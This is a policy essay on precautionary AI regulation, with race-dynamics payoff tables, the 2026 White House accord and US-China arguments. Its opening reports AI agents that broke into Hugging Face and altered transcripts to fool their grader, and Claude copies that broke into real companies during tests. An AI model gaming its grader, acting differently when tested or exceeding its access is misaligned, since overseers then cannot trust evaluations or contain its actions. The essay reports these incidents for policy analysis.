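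Because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their emissions-cheating software on purpose, investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model can come to recognize when it is being tested without anyone programming it to, and developers don't know how to remove that ability reliably. AI agents may also interfere with the test itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to trick their automated grader by changing the transcripts of their actions.

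A model can also wrongly treat real systems as part of a test. According to the Hindustan Times column, a setup error left some of Anthropic's test systems connected to the internet when they were meant to be sealed, and copies of Claude broke into real companies during safety exercises. Anthropic found the cases only by searching 141,006 test runs.

All this strengthens the case for precaution, because passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a set of brakes. It is also a reason to check how models behave in ordinary use, as it was with Volkswagen's cars.

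### Copies and replacements

In March 2019, after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the type within days. The airlines knew where each of their aircraft was. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers even faster, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once they have been published. This makes the case for checks before release stronger for models whose weights will be published, and slightly weaker for models that stay on the company's computers, provided that nobody steals the weights.

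Aircraft designs also last much longer than AI models. Boeing first flew the 737 in 1967 and still builds versions of it, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI. He writes that in four years, AI models have gone from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

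Certifying a new airliner often takes five years or more, and an AI model that waited that long would be obsolete. This is a reason not to copy aviation's procedure for each model, but a regulator could still supervise the developer's testing, security and incident reporting, which continue from one model to the next. Rapid replacement means that a flawed model may be in use for only months, while a flawed airliner can fly for decades. But it also gives investigators less time to study a model before its successor arrives, perhaps with different flaws.

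### Racing through a minefield

A lone driver who slows down in fog loses a few minutes, but a driver in a race may lose the prize, and would have even more to fear if the winner could dominate everyone else. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, compares AI development to a race through a minefield, in which each racer hopes to be ahead but any mine could endanger them all. Cautious developers have to go slowly enough not to set off a mine, yet fast enough that a reckless rival can't overpower them with more advanced AI.

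The minefield explains premise 4, that developers will not slow down enough on their own, better than the foggy road does. Only a foolish or reckless driver would go too fast on an empty foggy road, but sensible people may run through a minefield even though they would all rather walk. In 2025 Mint reported that American and Chinese companies were speeding up despite their misgivings, because each was convinced that the others would keep going if it slowed down.

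Katzke and Futerman give an example involving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the example, the United States believes that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which the United States considers equally disastrous. The United States therefore goes ahead. If an agreement reduced the 20% to 5%, the United States would hold back, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

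### When slowing down pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or "pause", which here means slowing down, since a country that pauses can still win. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both countries equally, while winning slowly carries no such risk.

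Suppose the countries are equally capable. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. A safe win is worth 100, coming second safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each country 500. The paper's formula then gives these expected results for the country choosing between the rows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
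| Slow down | 50 | −43 |
| Race | 8 | −33 |

A country does much better by slowing down than by racing if its rival also slows down, but racing is the less bad choice if the rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. With these numbers, slowing down is rational only if the country thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will too. If the loss from a catastrophe were only 200, that threshold would be about 79%.

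Trust is no longer enough if a catastrophe costs 100, the same as the value of a safe win:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50 | 6 |
| Race | 57 | 28 |

The two countries are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't solve this, because each country gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. A penalty of 22 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other country does.

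At the other extreme, if a catastrophe cost more than about 890, a country would do better to slow down even while its rival raced. Leaders who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be may therefore disagree about whether they need a treaty. The exact thresholds deserve little weight, because Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys that asked about different outcomes and gave figures from 5% to 31%.

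Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion: competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe would harm every competitor, whoever caused it, so the harm appears on both sides of each competitor's calculation and cancels out. Tan contrasts this with the RAND Corporation model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which stable cooperation is possible if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

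The models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether one competitor's caution reduces the total danger. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and the rival will keep accelerating, so holding back doesn't make anyone safer. In Roussel's model, a slow country still has an 18% chance of beating a racing one and so preventing the catastrophe, and that chance becomes more valuable as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan's remedies change the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe AI and by sharing the winner's gains so that losing matters less.

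### What companies did in September 2026

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the competitors, though the Hugging Face break-in at least changed what some of them said. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business endorsed Amodei's proposal within 48 hours of his September essay. Alberto adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to let independent evaluators into the company.

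The New Indian Express column replies that endorsements are easy to make when they name no rate of progress. It reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business telephoned President Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Elon Musk, one of the callers, had reversed himself before, calling for a moratorium in 2023 and launching his own model, Grok, months later.

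On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company training frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
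- an outside auditor who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that companies were already doing some of what it calls for. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

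None of the four steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. Audits could help with a trust dilemma by showing each company that its rivals were being careful, but under the accord the reports go to the company's own board. The voluntary promises that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 are not an encouraging precedent. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep those promises, and only some said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

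OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safety requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards follows the logic of the first payoff table, in which it can be rational to be careful only while others are. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their requirements. Each would also judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practices. This "Race to the Top" works best if Anthropic leads the industry, but Amodei admits that leading also speeds the industry up. Zvi objects that Anthropic is thereby encouraging others to race to superintelligence too. Competing for staff can probably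 spread safety practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

### The argument about China

American opponents of a slowdown say it would let China win the race. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump said there would be no second place and asked why he would cooperate when the United States was ahead. Chinese state media also criticized the idea. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

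Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips while the industry slows down. The New Indian Express column argues that slowing down is in tension with trying to widen the lead. It says Amodei's plan fits a version of Roussel's model in which the leading country slows down and the one behind races.

The formula shows why this can happen. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both countries made the same choice, and the harm from a catastrophe is 200. The leader then does better to slow down whether or not its rival does. The rival does better to race, because racing against a leader that slows down raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. So "China won't slow down" isn't by itself a good reason for a country with a large lead to keep racing, though it is a much better reason when the two countries are level.

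The column adds that in this model the rival stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. That is true of the rival's incentives, and it suggests that sharing evidence of danger with Beijing could deserve more attention than Amodei's September essay gives it, which is one sentence. But having fewer chips would still reduce the rival's chance of winning, and so the danger from its gamble.

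*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the quality of AI models depends mainly on computing power, in which the United States has the advantage, and less on new methods, which spread quickly between the countries or get stolen. If this is right, the United States can adopt any safety rule that delays it by less than its lead and still stay ahead. The risk of losing to China is therefore a weak objection to compulsory testing, though it has some force against a 90-day wait if the lead is short. It is strongest as an objection to an indefinite pause by the United States alone.

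### Who could enforce shared rules

Aircraft makers race too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames pressure to catch up with Airbus for Boeing's decision to hide the limitations of the 737 MAX. Competition therefore distinguishes AI from a lone driver, but hardly from aviation. The difference is that aviation regulators have power over every competitor. Boeing and Airbus each need approval to sell in the other's home market, and a country can refuse entry to foreign aircraft that it considers unsafe. American regulators have no such power over a Chinese AI model that people use in China.

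Advice to drive carefully is of limited use to a company that expects to lose by following it, so the remedy has to be a rule that also binds its rivals. Congress could make such a rule in the United States. Amodei considers regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, because it would cover those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, agrees that Congress must legislate but warns against handing the companies "the steering wheel" by letting them act as regulators. She recalls that Meta's attempts to govern itself, which began around 2018, did not stop it from concealing evidence of harm to children. She suggests compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. Breaking them up might make the race worse, since Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors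 to leave less room for a pause. But an industry of two or three companies that agree on how fast to develop AI is close to a cartel, as The American Conservative complains.

The inspectors also need independence. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but The New Indian Express column points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, not the bank. Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative.

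Enforcing an agreement between countries depends on what each can see the other doing. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. The column argues that nobody can measure how fast AI is improving itself, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

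Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They accept that countries are unlikely to control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are almost indistinguishable and thorough inspections could expose military secrets. But they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that are visible to satellites, and to be distinct from ordinary AI. That was easier to believe in 2024, before companies relied so heavily on AI models to build the next ones. Their argument that inspections don't have to be perfect in a trust dilemma is stronger. In the first payoff table, a country needs only 20% confidence that its rival will cooperate, though it needs far more if it considers a catastrophe less bad.

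The table sets out which way each difference cuts.

| Difference | Cars, aircraft and reactors | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Well known | The gravest are in dispute | Weakens it for costly measures such as a long pause |
| Uses | One main job | No fixed list | Changes the rule: test for dangers, not for fitness for a purpose |
| Response to testing | Rarely any | A model may recognise the test | Strengthens it, and favours checks in ordinary use |
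| Withdrawal | Authorities can ground a fleet | Easy on the company's computers, impossible for published weights | Strengthens it for published weights, slightly weakens it for the rest |
| Pace | Aircraft types last for decades | Companies replace models within months | Changes the rule: supervise the developer as well as the model |
| Competition | A lone driver gains by slowing down, and aircraft makers compete under common rules | A company or country may lose by slowing down alone | Strengthens it for shared rules, often weakens it for slowing down alone |
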